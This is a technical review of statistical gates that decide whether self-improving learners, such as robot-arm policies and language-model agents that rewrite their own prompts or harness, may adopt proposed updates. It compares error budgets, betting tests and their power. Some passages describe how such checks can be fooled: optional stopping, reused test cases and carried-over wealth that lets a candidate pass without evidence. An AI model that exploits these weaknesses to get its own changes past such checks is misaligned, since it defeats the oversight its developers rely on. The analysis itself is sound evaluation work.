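Suppose the arm handles ten equally common types of object, and grasping from the side would add 20 points of success on each. The log has enough side grasps for only three of the types, so SPIBB changes the policy for those three and copies the incumbent for the other seven. The average gain is 6 points instead of 20. The new policy meets a five-point contract, so the system adopts it and the round counts as a success. The miss rate and the gain-weighted misses are both zero, because the 20-point policy was never a candidate. If the threshold were so high that no type passed, the method would return a copy of the incumbent every round, and the record would still show no rejections.

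*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this kind of loss. A language model writes N answers to each question, and a separate scoring model picks one. A larger N usually helps at first, but it can lower accuracy if the scoring model increasingly picks answers that it mistakenly scores too highly. The incumbent policy is N = 1. One rule chooses the N with the highest estimated accuracy. A more cautious rule chooses the N with the highest lower bound on its gain over N = 1, and keeps N = 1 if no bound is positive.

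The logged answers all come from the incumbent, so large values of N produce extreme weights. An answer that outscores nearly all others has a weight close to N, and an average answer has a weight close to zero. At N = 256, a log of 3,973 questions was equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones.

The table shows average gains in accuracy over 100 repetitions on a set of school mathematics problems. Skywork and OASST are the scoring models.

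| Language model and scorer | Estimate | Highest estimate | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | Weights only | 21.86 | 16.17 |
| | Doubly robust | 22.91 | 20.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | Weights only | 13.95 | 8.86 |
| | Doubly robust | 15.07 | 14.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | Weights only | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| | Doubly robust | 2.91 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | Weights only | −0.84 | 0.00 |
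| | Doubly robust | −0.82 | −0.19 |

With the Skywork scorer, neither the cautious rule nor the rule that followed the highest estimate did any harm, so caution only lost points. On Llama, it lost about five points with weights alone and one point with the doubly robust estimate. With the OASST scorer on Qwen, N = 1 was already the best choice. In that setting, following the highest estimate did harm in 77% of runs with weights alone, and the cautious rule reduced this to 1%.

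The doubly robust estimate gives up less of the gain, but the cautious rule still did harm in 14% of runs when it used this estimate on Qwen with OASST. At N = 256, the estimate's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the models, so some of its extra acceptances may come from intervals that are too narrow.

The averages in the table combine runs that kept N = 1 with runs that chose too small an N. A separate simulation by Schweisthal and colleagues shows the smaller choices more clearly. The best N was 8. The median choice was 8 for the rule that followed the highest estimate and 4 for the cautious rule, so at least half of the cautious rule's runs adopted a change. With weights alone, the cautious rule's average gain was 0.062, compared with 0.068 for the other rule and 0.071 for the best N. Counting rejections would miss this loss in runs that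 adopted a smaller improvement.

To measure the effect of caution, an auditor can train a second policy on the same log without it, then run both policies on separate cases or in a simulator. The difference in performance is the benefit lost to caution, or the loss it prevented if the second policy is worse. The share of decisions in which the new policy copies the incumbent is easier to compute, but it does not show whether the copied decisions were worth changing.

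## Testing one proposed update after another

The more updates a gate tests, the more likely it is to accept at least one by mistake. Suppose the robot arm's gate has a 5% chance of false acceptance in each decision, and it tests 20 candidates on fresh trials, none of them better than the incumbent. The chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 100 such candidates, it is over 99%. An engineer can lower this chance by making each test stricter, but the gate then rejects more real improvements.

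### How errors build up

Fresh trials use a lot of resources, so many systems test every candidate on the same small set of cases. The system accepts changes that happen to suit those cases and builds later changes on them, so the score rises while performance elsewhere stays the same. ZayxShawn measured this with language-model agents that had no large improvement available. One rule kept any prompt edit that raised the score on 40 reused problems. It adopted 13 to 21 edits per run on average, and the audit found no improvement in 72% to 100% of them. The smallest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

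A lucky score can also block later improvements. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, describes AgenticRobotics, a system in which a language model manages the retraining of a robot policy. In one simulated campaign, a policy's score of 63% over 100 episodes became the record to beat, but it averaged only 56.5% over 1,200 episodes. The promotion rule required a score eight points above the record. A new policy with a true success rate of 65% would have needed to score at least 71% in 100 episodes, which happens about 12% of the time. Against an accurate record of 56.5%, it would have passed about 54% of the time. The later candidates scored 47% to 55%, so there is no sign that the inflated record blocked a good one.

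*Optional stopping*, which means checking results as they arrive and stopping when they look good, causes errors even with a single candidate. Yu simulated two equally good policies and applied an ordinary paired test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. The test should have been wrong 5% of the time, but it promoted the new policy in 16.1% of runs.

### Dividing an error budget

As in the earlier calculations, a gate can keep the chance of any false acceptance at or below δ by dividing δ among its attempts. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, call this *alpha-spending* and warn that it has very low power when there are many tests.

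An equal schedule gives each of B planned attempts δ/B. A harmonic schedule gives attempt t a share of δ/(t × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B. Ma and Wu's inverse-square schedule gives it 6δ/(π²t²). The table uses a budget of δ = 5% and B = 100 planned attempts. The figures in brackets are the approximate power to accept the arm's six-point gain with 1,000 attempts per policy. That power was 92% when one test had the full 5%.

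| Schedule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 10 | Attempt 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.05% (40%) | 0.05% (40%) | 0.05% (40%) |
| Harmonic | 0.96% (75%) | 0.096% (47%) | 0.0096% (24%) |
| Inverse-square | 3.0% (88%) | 0.030% (34%) | 0.00030% (7%) |

The inverse-square schedule uses 94% of its budget on the first ten attempts. This works well if the best candidates come early, but a learner whose first ten proposals are useless will use up most of the budget before it proposes anything good. The equal schedule gives late candidates a better chance, but it misses more than half of these six-point gains from the start.

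The equal and harmonic schedules also require the engineer to choose B in advance, and nothing is left for attempt 101. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes a schedule without this limit:

δₖ = δ / (Z k ln²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39.

With a 5% budget, attempts 1, 10 and 100 get 3.1%, 0.026% and 0.00069%. The last share is more than twice what the inverse-square rule gives, but it raises the power in the arm example only from 7% to 9%. The value of Z matters because the shares must add up to δ. Sengupta points out that setting Z to 2, which looks like a natural choice, would exceed the budget by 69%.

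At attempt 100 under the inverse-square schedule, the arm would need about 3,800 trials per policy instead of 1,000 to restore its power to 92%. Old grasps that an update leaves unchanged take fewer trials to check. In the earlier example with three comparisons, the paired-binomial requirement rises from 117 pairs at attempt 1 to 207 at attempt 10 and 297 at attempt 100.

Another approach is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of adoptions that are false. Ramdas and colleagues study rules that draw on an error budget for each test and restore some of it with each acceptance. A gate that accepts often can then use more lenient tests than under alpha-spending. But a long series of bad candidates can use up the budget and leave the gate almost unable to accept anything, which they call *alpha-death*. The opposite problem is *piggybacking*, where a run of successes builds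 up so much budget that the gate becomes too lenient just as the candidates get worse. They address these problems by giving recent decisions more weight and by pausing testing when the budget is low until the rule can restart.

Wu and colleagues argue against using the false discovery rate for self-modifying systems, because one harmful change stays in the system and affects everything built on it. This is a good argument where nobody would notice or reverse a bad update. It is weaker for a robot arm that is closely monitored and has a stored copy of its old policy. The arm's owner might accept a few bad updates in return for more good ones.

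### Betting on each disagreement

PACE, which ZayxShawn proposed in June 2026, avoids the errors from optional stopping by treating a test as a series of bets. It runs candidate and incumbent on the same cases and discards the ties, where both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on each remaining pair. The wealth E changes as follows:

- if the candidate wins the pair, E becomes E × (1 + λ);
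- if the incumbent wins, E becomes E × (1 − λ).

The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth E reaches 1/α, and rejects it if the cases run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most an even chance of winning each pair, so E does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The gate can therefore check E after every case and stop early without raising its false acceptance rate above α.

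With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the wealth must reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 1.5⁷ = 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so the candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses. Each loss halves the wealth, which increases the required margin. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

PACE's standard test has 40 cases. If the two versions disagree on only four of them, the wealth cannot exceed 1.5⁴, or 5.1, so the gate cannot accept the candidate even if it wins all four, a measured gain of ten points. A candidate that never loses a pair needs eight wins to pass. It passes only about 4% of the time if its true gain is ten points, 56% if the gain is 20 points, and 94% if it is 30 points.

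Running more cases does not always help. At λ = 0.5, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. Suppose a candidate wins on 12% of cases and loses on 8%. It is four points better but wins only 60% of disagreements, so there is a better than even chance that PACE will never accept it, however many cases it runs. A smaller bet of 0.2 would let its wealth grow to 20 after about 150 disagreements, or roughly 750 cases, but a candidate with no losses would then need 17 wins instead of eight. A smaller bet and a larger test set therefore suit an engineer who expects small gains.

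### The improvements PACE kept and missed

In ZayxShawn's main experiments, removing the harmful instruction planted in the starting prompt raised accuracy by about 57 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 74 on a 3-billion-parameter one. PACE adopted only this change in each of its five runs per model, and the audit found no false adoptions. The rule that accepted any edit with a higher score gained the same 57 points on the smaller model but averaged only 54 on the larger one, because harmful edits sometimes undid its progress.

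PACE also used about 18% fewer test cases than that rule because it could stop early. A paired test with a fixed number of cases led to the same adoptions and gains, so the experiment does not show that betting finds more improvements.

These planted gains are too large to reveal much about power. A 57-point gain produces about 23 wins in 40 cases, and PACE needs only eight. PACE also kept the improvement when ZayxShawn varied α between 0.01 and 0.10 and the number of cases between 20 and 80, but that result is not very informative either, because even the strictest α requires only 12 straight wins.

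A second version of the experiment used a milder instruction that only discouraged the agent from reasoning. As mentioned earlier, PACE gained 14 points in this version, and the rule that kept any higher score gained 18. An 18-point gain produces about seven wins in 40 cases, one fewer than PACE needs, so a single test would accept it about 43% of the time even without losses. PACE did better than this, perhaps because the learner could propose removing the instruction more than once. Its average gain of 14 points is roughly what we would expect if it found the improvement in four runs out of five.

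ZayxShawn also tried a false-discovery-rate rule with decaying memory. In three runs on the 57-point gain, the rule lost the whole improvement at α = 0.01. With α back at 0.05 and only 20 test cases, it gained 41 points. The default settings in Ramdas and colleagues' paper may explain the loss. At α = 0.01, they set the first test's level at 0.025% and the second's at 0.0054%. A betting test with λ = 0.5 would need 21 straight wins to pass the first and 25 to pass the second, but the planted gain yields only about 23. ZayxShawn may have used other settings, but the calculation shows how a correction for many tests can reject even a large improvement.

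PACE avoids this loss by making no correction. Its guarantee covers each candidate and not the whole run, as ZayxShawn states. If the learner proposes 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, PACE may falsely accept up to five on average. The guarantee also assumes that each candidate's results are new evidence, although the learner may have shaped the candidate around the same 40 problems. PACE adopted almost nothing in the runs with no large gain available, but there were only three runs per model.

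PACE could give a guarantee for the whole run if each new candidate had to reach a threshold based on its share of an error budget. Under the inverse-square schedule with a 5% budget, the first candidate would need nine straight wins, the tenth 20 and the hundredth 32. With only 40 cases, the hundredth candidate would have to win at least 32, so the gate would miss almost every realistic improvement by then. The gate would also need fresh cases for each candidate.

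### Saving the budget for confirmations

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2025, keeps an error budget for the whole run but divides it among fewer candidates. In its image-classification experiments, *screening* first compares each candidate with the incumbent over four to six pairs of short training runs. If the average gain exceeds 0.4 or 0.8 points, depending on the experiment, the candidate moves on to *confirmation*, which uses 12 to 30 pairs of longer runs with new random seeds. Screening cannot accept a candidate, so only confirmations need a share of the error budget.

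The ordinary harmonic schedule reduces the share in every round, even if no candidate reaches confirmation. Wu and colleagues' *confirm-triggered* schedule reduces it only after a confirmation. Suppose the arm's learner proposes 100 candidates and the hundredth is the tenth to reach confirmation. The hundredth candidate's share is 0.096% under the confirm-triggered schedule, compared with 0.0096% under the ordinary one. In the earlier table, this increase raises the power from 24% to 47%.

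Wu and colleagues compared these two schedules in the test described earlier, where they added four points to a candidate's measured accuracy at confirmation. The confirm-triggered version accepted the improvement in round 1. The harmonic version ran its four confirmations in rounds 3 to 6 and accepted nothing. Their reported spending implies a 10% budget over six rounds, so the confirm-triggered version accepted at a level of 4.1%, while the harmonic version's level was 1.4% in round 3 and fell to 0.7% by round 6.

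This is weaker evidence for the new schedule than it seems, because both schedules allow 4.1% in round 1. The confirm-triggered version could accept early because its screening sent a candidate forward in that round and the other version's did not. The new schedule would have helped in round 3, where allowing 4.1% instead of 1.4% makes the Hoeffding allowance about 14% smaller, but the experiment does not show whether that would have been enough. Wu and colleagues call the confirm-triggered version's rejections in rounds 5 and 6 correct, but if they added the four points there as well, the gate may have missed two more improvements.

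### Losses at screening

The confirm-triggered schedule saves error budget only by dropping candidates at screening, and some of those may be good. In the ten-round test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the first five proposals were dropped after at most six pairs of runs, with measured gains of at most 0.25 points. Wu and colleagues did not audit the dropped proposals, so nobody knows how many were improvements. In the earlier image-classifier example, the screening and confirmation results differed by almost seven points, and an error of that size in the other direction would hide a substantial gain.

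Suppose the arm's screening gives each policy 100 attempts and drops any candidate with a measured gain below four points. It will drop about 37% of candidates with a true gain of six points. The harmonic schedule has 75% power at the first confirmation, so the whole process accepts only about 47% of these candidates. The guarantee against false acceptances still holds, so the error budget does not reflect this loss. An auditor has to sample candidates dropped at screening as well as those the gate rejected.

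Ma and Wu tested their paired gate with and without an approximate model of the task that screened candidates. The gate missed 60.4% of opportunities with the model and 58.4% without it. The difference is small, and the two versions received different candidates after the first round, but the model did not help much.

One way to recover some of the beneficial updates that a gate rejects is to give them another chance. In Sengupta's design, an agent rewrites the software around a fixed language model. If the gate rejects a rewrite that produced a good solution to a programming task, the rewrite can return to the queue a limited number of times. The system keeps the good solution even if the gate rejects the rewrite. Sengupta warns that the gate may keep rejecting every rewrite indefinitely. Sengupta left the gate out of the live experiments because it took too long to run, so there is no evidence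 yet on how many improvements the retries would recover.

### Carrying wealth to the next candidate

PACE resets its wealth to 1 for each candidate. The Statistical Gödel Machine also uses a betting test, but Wu and colleagues define its wealth as a running product over all candidates, so its decision on one candidate depends partly on how earlier ones performed.

Suppose PACE carried its wealth forward in the same way. A bad candidate wins two pairs and loses six, which leaves a wealth of 1.5² × 0.5⁶, or 0.035. The next candidate needs 16 straight wins instead of eight. After a few more bad candidates, the gate would reject almost any improvement.

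Wu and colleagues also set λ to 1, which stakes the whole wealth on every result. If each result were either a win or a loss, a single loss would reduce the wealth to zero, and the betting test could never accept anything again. Their experiments used differences in average scores, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so a loss would normally shrink the wealth without reducing it to zero.

Carrying wealth forward can also cause false acceptances. Suppose a good candidate wins seven pairs in a row, which brings the wealth to 17.1, and then runs out of cases. The gate rejects it, which is a missed improvement. The next candidate is no better than the incumbent, but winning its first disagreement would bring the wealth above 20, and it has an even chance of doing so. The guarantee fails because its proof assumes that every candidate that contributed to the wealth is no better than the incumbent.

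Accepting an update makes this problem worse because Wu and colleagues' main algorithm does not reset the wealth afterwards, so the next candidate can start above the threshold and pass with no evidence in its favour. The more detailed algorithm in their appendix accepts only when a lower confidence bound is above zero. They report such bounds for their real acceptances, so the flaw may not have affected those results. Starting each candidate with a wealth of 1 and setting its threshold from its own share of the error budget avoids both problems.

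### Comparing the power of different gates

Yu compared several promotion rules in 200,000 simulated repetitions, using an incumbent policy that succeeds 56.5% of the time. The power figures are for a new policy whose true success rate is eight percentage points higher. The sequential rules checked the results every 100 episodes and stopped by episode 1,200.

| Rule | False promotions | Power at +8 points | Average episodes |
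|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 12-point margin | 4.9% | 0.31 | 100 |
| 1.5 times the confidence allowance | 0.2% | not given | 100 |
| Ordinary paired test, checked repeatedly | 16.1% | not given | not given |
| Betting test | 0.3% | 0.61 | 920 |
| Mixture sequential test | 0.7% | 0.86 | 700 |

The fixed 12-point margin missed 69% of the eight-point improvements. The rule based on the confidence allowance is stricter because it requires a measured gain of about 20 points with 100 episodes per policy. It would accept about 4% of these improvements, according to a normal approximation that closely matches Yu's figures for the 12-point margin.

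The betting test and the *mixture sequential test* both allow repeated checks. The mixture test compares how well the results fit a range of possible gains with how well they fit no gain, so the engineer does not have to guess the size of the improvement. In this simulation, it found more improvements than the betting test and used fewer episodes. Its advantage may depend on the tests' settings. Both tests had false promotion rates far below 5%, so both could have been less strict.

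Most of the increase in power over the 12-point margin comes from running more episodes. By the same approximation, a single test with 700 episodes per policy and a 0.7% error rate would have a power of about 0.73. The mixture test reaches 0.86 with the same average number of episodes because it stops early when the results are clear and continues when they are not. An engineer who can run only 100 episodes per candidate would gain little from either sequential test.

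Yu's error rates for the sequential tests also depend on proper pairing. When the simulation added separate random disturbances to each policy's results, false promotions rose to between 11.8% and 50.5% for all the rules that update after every episode, including the betting test. The robot arm could face such disturbances if the incumbent ran in the morning and the candidate in the afternoon, after the lighting had changed.

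## Measuring the learning a gate prevents

To measure the learning a gate prevents, an engineer has to run the learner under different gates and compare the results. Power and miss rates describe the gate's decisions, but they don't show how much better the robot arm would be after a year if the gate had decided differently, because each decision also changes what the arm practises next and which candidates its training produces.

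One way is to record a single sequence of candidates and show it to every gate. In this *common stream*, the gates' decisions don't affect which candidates come next, so if one gate accepts 30 candidates and another accepts five, the difference is due to the gates. But a common stream doesn't show the consequences of a decision. If a gate rejects the arm's new grasp in round 2, the candidate it receives in round 3 was still trained from a policy that has that grasp.

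In a *closed loop*, each gate has its own learner, which continues training without the updates the gate rejects. The learner's final performance therefore reflects both the loss of later improvements that a rejection prevented and any gain that the next round of training recovered. But the gates soon receive different candidates, so a gate may reject more updates because it is stricter or because its learner is stuck with an old policy and proposes worse ones.

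An engineer needs the common stream to find out what a gate's rule does and the closed loop to find out how much the rule matters. A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee progress. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot agent that went through 123 rounds of learning new skills. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never completed the target task.

### A pushing task with known answers

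Ma and Wu used both designs on a simulated robot that gives an object one push. The target is between 0.5 and 1 unit away, and the push succeeds if the object stops within 0.06 units of it. Ten tasks differ only in how far the object slides for a given push. The policy calculates the push as

push = (shared setting + task setting) × distance to target.

An update to the shared setting affects every task, while an update to a task's own setting affects only that task.

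The policy starts trained on two tasks, and the other eight arrive one per round with 32 demonstrations each. Training then produces four candidates. Two are trained only on the newest task and may change the shared setting, which can ruin performance on older tasks. The third uses *replay*, training on stored demonstrations of old tasks along with the new ones. The fourth changes only the new task's own setting. An approximate model of the object's motion determines which candidate goes to the gate.

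The contract requires a candidate to gain at least five points on the new task and lose no more than five points on any old task. Ma and Wu repeated the eight rounds with 32 random seeds, giving 256 rounds in which the order of the tasks, the demonstrations and the starting conditions varied. Their audit of all 4,096 starting conditions per task, described earlier, showed exactly which candidates met the contract.

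The common stream came from a separate learner that adopted the candidate with the new task setting in every round, whatever the gates decided. Of the 256 rounds, 233 offered at least one beneficial candidate. The table shows how many updates each gate accepted when it could use up to 200, 2,000 or 20,000 episodes per round.

| Gate | 200 episodes | 2,000 episodes | 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
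| Paired binomial | 0 | 81 | 229 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 | 0 | 195 |
| Hoeffding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These gates differ greatly in how many opportunities they missed, but not in false acceptances, because no accepted update broke the contract. The paired gate missed all 233 opportunities with 200 episodes, 152 with 2,000 and four with 20,000.

The gates had the same candidates and number of trials, so the difference comes from how they calculate the allowance for noise. The zeros follow from the requirements worked out earlier. The first round has three comparisons, so 20,000 episodes give 3,333 pairs for each, but Hoeffding's rule needs 4,229. With 2,000 episodes there are 333 pairs, but empirical Bernstein needs 559. With 200 there are 33, but the paired rule needs 117. Later rounds have more comparisons and are harder to pass. Even with 20,000 episodes, empirical Bernstein has 1,000 pairs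 per comparison in the eighth round but needs 1,060, which probably explains most of the 38 opportunities it missed.

Ma and Wu also tried accepting every candidate that the approximate model predicted would meet the contract, without running fresh trials. This rule accepted 215 updates and missed 19 opportunities. One of the 215 broke the contract by gaining too little.

### What happened when the decisions counted

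The closed-loop runs used the 2,000-episode limit. In the table, final success is the average over all ten tasks. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best success rate after it arrived to its success rate at the end.

| Rule | Adopted | Broke the contract | Missed opportunities | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | – | 233 of 233 | 31.4% | 0 points |
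| Always adopt a fit to the newest task | 256 | 255 | 154 of 155 | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Always adopt the replay candidate | 256 | 15 | 0 of 241 | 100% | 0 points |
| Trust the approximate model | 223 | 6 | 24 of 241 | 98.4% | 0.5 points |
| Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein gate | 0 | – | 233 of 233 | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Paired gate | 95 | 0 | 145 of 240 | 59.6% | 0 points |

The paired gate adopted no bad updates and its learner forgot nothing, but the gate missed 60.4% of its opportunities. Compared with never updating, replay without a gate gained 68.6 points and the gated learner gained 28.2, so the gate prevented about 59% of the available improvement. This is close to the miss rate because every task counts equally and the learner forgot nothing. The two figures could differ widely if some updates mattered much more than others.

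The gated learner and the replay learner did not always use the same type of candidate, so the gate may not explain the whole 40 points. The rule that relied on the approximate model is a better comparison because it selected candidates in the same way as the paired gate and differed only in its test for adopting them. It finished at 98.4%, so the gate's requirement for fresh evidence explains nearly all of the loss.

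Replay made more false acceptances than the gate, at 5.9% of its adoptions compared with none. But all 15 of those updates were false acceptances because they gained too little, and none caused forgetting. By contrast, always adopting a fit to the newest task left the policy worse than never updating it. Replay prevented that harm, as a gate would have.

The results for the rule that relied on the approximate model show why testing on the common stream isn't enough. On the common stream, none of the rule's adoptions damaged an old task by more than the contract allowed. In the closed loop, six did, perhaps because the learner kept building on updates that had changed the shared setting. The test was also easy for this rule, because objects in this simulator move in proportion to the push, as the model assumed. A similar model was badly wrong in the earlier experiment with a curved response.

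The simulation also favors replay, because the learner could store every demonstration and a single policy could perform all ten tasks perfectly. The 40-point loss therefore comes from a setting where a learner with no gate could do very well. A large neural network that shares most of its parameters between tasks might forget much more, which would make the gate more useful. But its outputs would probably also differ from its old version's more often, so the gate would reject more updates.

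### Why the paired gate stops after three updates

The paired gate made 95 adoptions in 32 runs. A version that chose candidates without the approximate model made 96, exactly three in every run. The fixed trial budget limits adoptions to about three per run because it has to cover one more old task after each adoption. The table applies the paired-binomial formula to Ma and Wu's settings, assuming that candidates change nothing on old tasks and that the gate adopts an update on each of its first three attempts. Ma and Wu did not publish this calculation.

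| Attempt | Comparisons | Pairs available for each | Pairs needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 333 | 117 |
| 2 | 4 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 | 170 |
| 4 | 6 | 166 | 185 |

On the fourth attempt, the gate is 19 pairs short of its requirement, which keeps rising after that, so it never accepts another update. By then the policy has learned five of the ten tasks, which account for about 50 points of its 59.6% success rate. The rest comes from tasks that the shared setting happens to suit.

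A run that misses an early opportunity can still reach three adoptions, because the third can come as late as the sixth attempt. With only two updates adopted, the gate still has 200 pairs per comparison, and it needs 197 on the sixth attempt and 203 on the seventh. On the common stream, the number of old tasks rose every round whether or not the gate accepted anything, so the gate could accept updates only in the first three rounds. This probably explains why it accepted fewer updates there (81) than in the closed loop (95).

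The gate keeps using episodes after it can no longer accept any update. In a run that adopts the first three updates, the other five attempts use 9,960 of the 15,958 episodes. For a robot arm that makes one grasp a minute, that is almost a week of testing in which no update can be adopted.

Much of this loss comes from giving every round the same limit. The first seven attempts need at least 15,714 episodes in total, less than the 16,000 allowed for the whole run. If the limit had started low and risen each round, the same total could in principle have supported seven adoptions instead of three. This assumes that the candidates change nothing on old tasks and make large gains on new ones.

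### When most proposals make things worse

*Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the study of robot-agent software mentioned at the start, came to the opposite conclusion about ungated learning. In the study, a language model controlled a simulated robot arm, and a second model repeatedly revised the *harness*, the prompts, tools and control rules that the first model used. The study compared a learner that adopted every revision with a gated learner that applied the champion–challenger rule to a fixed set of cases.

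With 100 cases per round, the learner that adopted every revision rose from 42% success on those cases to 47% in round 5, then fell to 34% by round 8. With 20 cases per round, it fell from 40% to 15% within 20 rounds. The gated learner's 16-point gain on separate tasks, described earlier, also came with 100 cases per round. In that run, 22 of the 30 revisions scored no better than the incumbent, and many scored much worse. The gate therefore had many bad revisions to reject, whereas replay in the pushing simulation produced no harmful candidates, so a gate there could only slow learning.

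This gate also adopted few revisions when it had little evidence. With five cases per round, most revisions tied with the incumbent, and the gate adopted only one over 30 rounds, compared with eight when it had 100 cases per round. Wei and colleagues ran one campaign at each size, so chance may explain part of the difference.

They also tested some of the rejected versions on the separate tasks, which few studies do. The versions the gate adopted averaged 54.0% success, and those it rejected averaged 50.9%, about the same as the original harness. Some of the rejected versions may therefore have been improvements. The 20 versions tested were not a random sample, so a miss rate cannot be calculated from these averages.

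Closed-loop comparisons often change more than the gate. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Robo-COP, the system whose verified updates beat unverified retraining on a fixed schedule by eight points. But Robo-COP also decided when to retrain, while the unverified version retrained every 30 trials, so the eight-point difference combines the effects of better timing and the gate. A version that never retrained did only one point worse than the fixed schedule. Robo-COP beat that version by 5.5 points even on the four tasks where Robo-COP ended with its original policy, so differences of several points can arise without a policy update.

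Robo-COP's gate rejected five of 12 candidates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rejections prevented real losses. Their evidence comes from the four tasks where the gate rejected the first candidate. On three of them, the version that adopted every candidate did worse than the one that never retrained. This evidence is only suggestive, because the version that adopted everything used policies from its own training, not the ones Robo-COP rejected. On three of the four tasks, Robo-COP adopted the next candidate it trained, so the first rejection delayed learning there without stopping it. The study does not measure how much the delay hurt performance.

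*GRASP* (2026), which studies language-model agents that edit a library of written skills, uses a more careful control. Its control runs carry out all of the gate's validation trials but do not act on the results. These runs reached 70.8% and 67.2% success, compared with 88.8% for the full system, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gate's benefit. None of five other learning methods exceeded 62.2% with the same gate added, so a gate that works well with one learner may help another much less. Robot researchers could use the same control by running every check and then adopting the candidate regardless of the results.

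### Choosing among saved checkpoints

A study by Yu compares selection rules on eight checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of a robot policy. The checkpoints are close to a common stream because Yu had already saved them all, so no rule could change them. Yu tested each one in simulation on ten tasks. Before looking at any scores, Yu set aside five tasks for the final evaluation and let the rules use only the other five.

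| Rule | Success on the final tasks | Loss against the last checkpoint | False promotions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last checkpoint | 60.00% | 0 points | – |
| Four selectors without a gate | 54.04–54.40% | 5.60–5.96 points | – |
| Betting test | 53.94% | 6.06 points | 0.067 |
| 8-point margin | 51.84% | 8.15 points | 0.005 |
| 12-point margin | 50.00% | 10.00 points | 0.001 |

Every rule that relied on measurements did worse than taking the last checkpoint, which required no testing. Among the three gates, the one with the 12-point margin had the fewest false promotions but chose the worst policies. An engineer who looked only at false promotions would pick that gate.

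The gates' refusal to promote better checkpoints explains only part of these losses. The selectors without a gate had no margin to meet but still lost at least 5.6 points, because the selection tasks favoured different checkpoints from the final tasks. The gates relied on the same selection tasks. One ungated selector took the checkpoint with the highest score and lost 5.96 points, so subtracting 5.96 from each gate's loss gives a rough estimate of how many points it lost by refusing promotions.

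| Gate | Loss from misleading tasks | Extra loss from refusals | Share due to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 5.96 points | 0.10 points | 2% |
| 8-point margin | 5.96 points | 2.19 points | 27% |
| 12-point margin | 5.96 points | 4.04 points | 40% |

This split assumes that each gate would otherwise have chosen the checkpoint with the highest score. The 12-point gate averaged exactly 50.00%, which suggests that it almost never left its starting checkpoint. A more lenient gate would have recovered about four points, but recovering the other six would have required selection tasks that better represented the final ones. Yu found that giving the ungated selectors more trials on the same tasks barely helped.

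The comparison uses only one training run, and in that run the last checkpoint happened to be the best. As Yu points out, this is the most favorable case for always taking the newest checkpoint, and a run that got worse near the end would probably reverse the result. In Yu's other campaign, described earlier, always taking the newest candidate would have lost roughly two to ten points.

The 60% figure is also uncertain. It comes from 100 episodes, which gives a standard error of about five points, and it is the highest of eight scores, so luck probably raised it somewhat. This would exaggerate all the losses in the table, but it matters less for the differences between the gates.

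### The price of staying near a baseline

Bandit theory gives a mathematical estimate of how much reward a learner loses by being cautious. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it picks. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) adds a safety condition. Its example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any time.

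Let μ₀ be the average reward of the existing option, α the permitted loss, and μ(Iₛ) the average reward of the option chosen in round s. The learner must satisfy

μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(Iₜ) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t

after every round t. The left side minus the right side is the learner's *budget*. Each use of the existing option adds αμ₀ to this budget. Trying an option that earns nothing takes away (1 − α)μ₀. With α at 10%, the learner has to use the existing option nine times to pay for one such trial. With α at 1%, it has to use it 99 times.

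Their method tries the most promising option whenever a lower confidence bound shows that the budget will stay at or above zero, and uses the existing option otherwise. With K alternatives and n rounds, its regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. An ordinary learner without the safety condition has regret of order √(nKL), so KL/(αμ₀) is the additional price of safety. Wu, Shariff and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce this price below the order of K/(αμ₀). Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the price.

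The regret added by the safety constraint matters less in a long run, because √(nKL) keeps growing while KL/(αμ₀) hardly changes. Ignoring constants and L, this added regret is the larger part of the total for about the first K/(αμ₀)² rounds. With four alternatives and an existing option that has an average reward of 0.5, this is 1,600 rounds if α is 10% and 160,000 if α is 1%. A simpler strategy uses only the existing option until it has built up enough margin to cover any later loss. This multiplies the regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the 10% case.

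The learner in these results slows down, whereas Ma and Wu's gate stops altogether. The bandit learner has the same options throughout and keeps all its evidence about them, so it can eventually test each one properly. An update gate receives new candidates every round and needs fresh evidence for each. The bandit condition also allows a poor choice if earlier rewards make up for it, whereas a contract that protects every old task does not let a gain on one task offset a loss on another. The formula therefore cannot predict how much learning a particular update gate will prevent.

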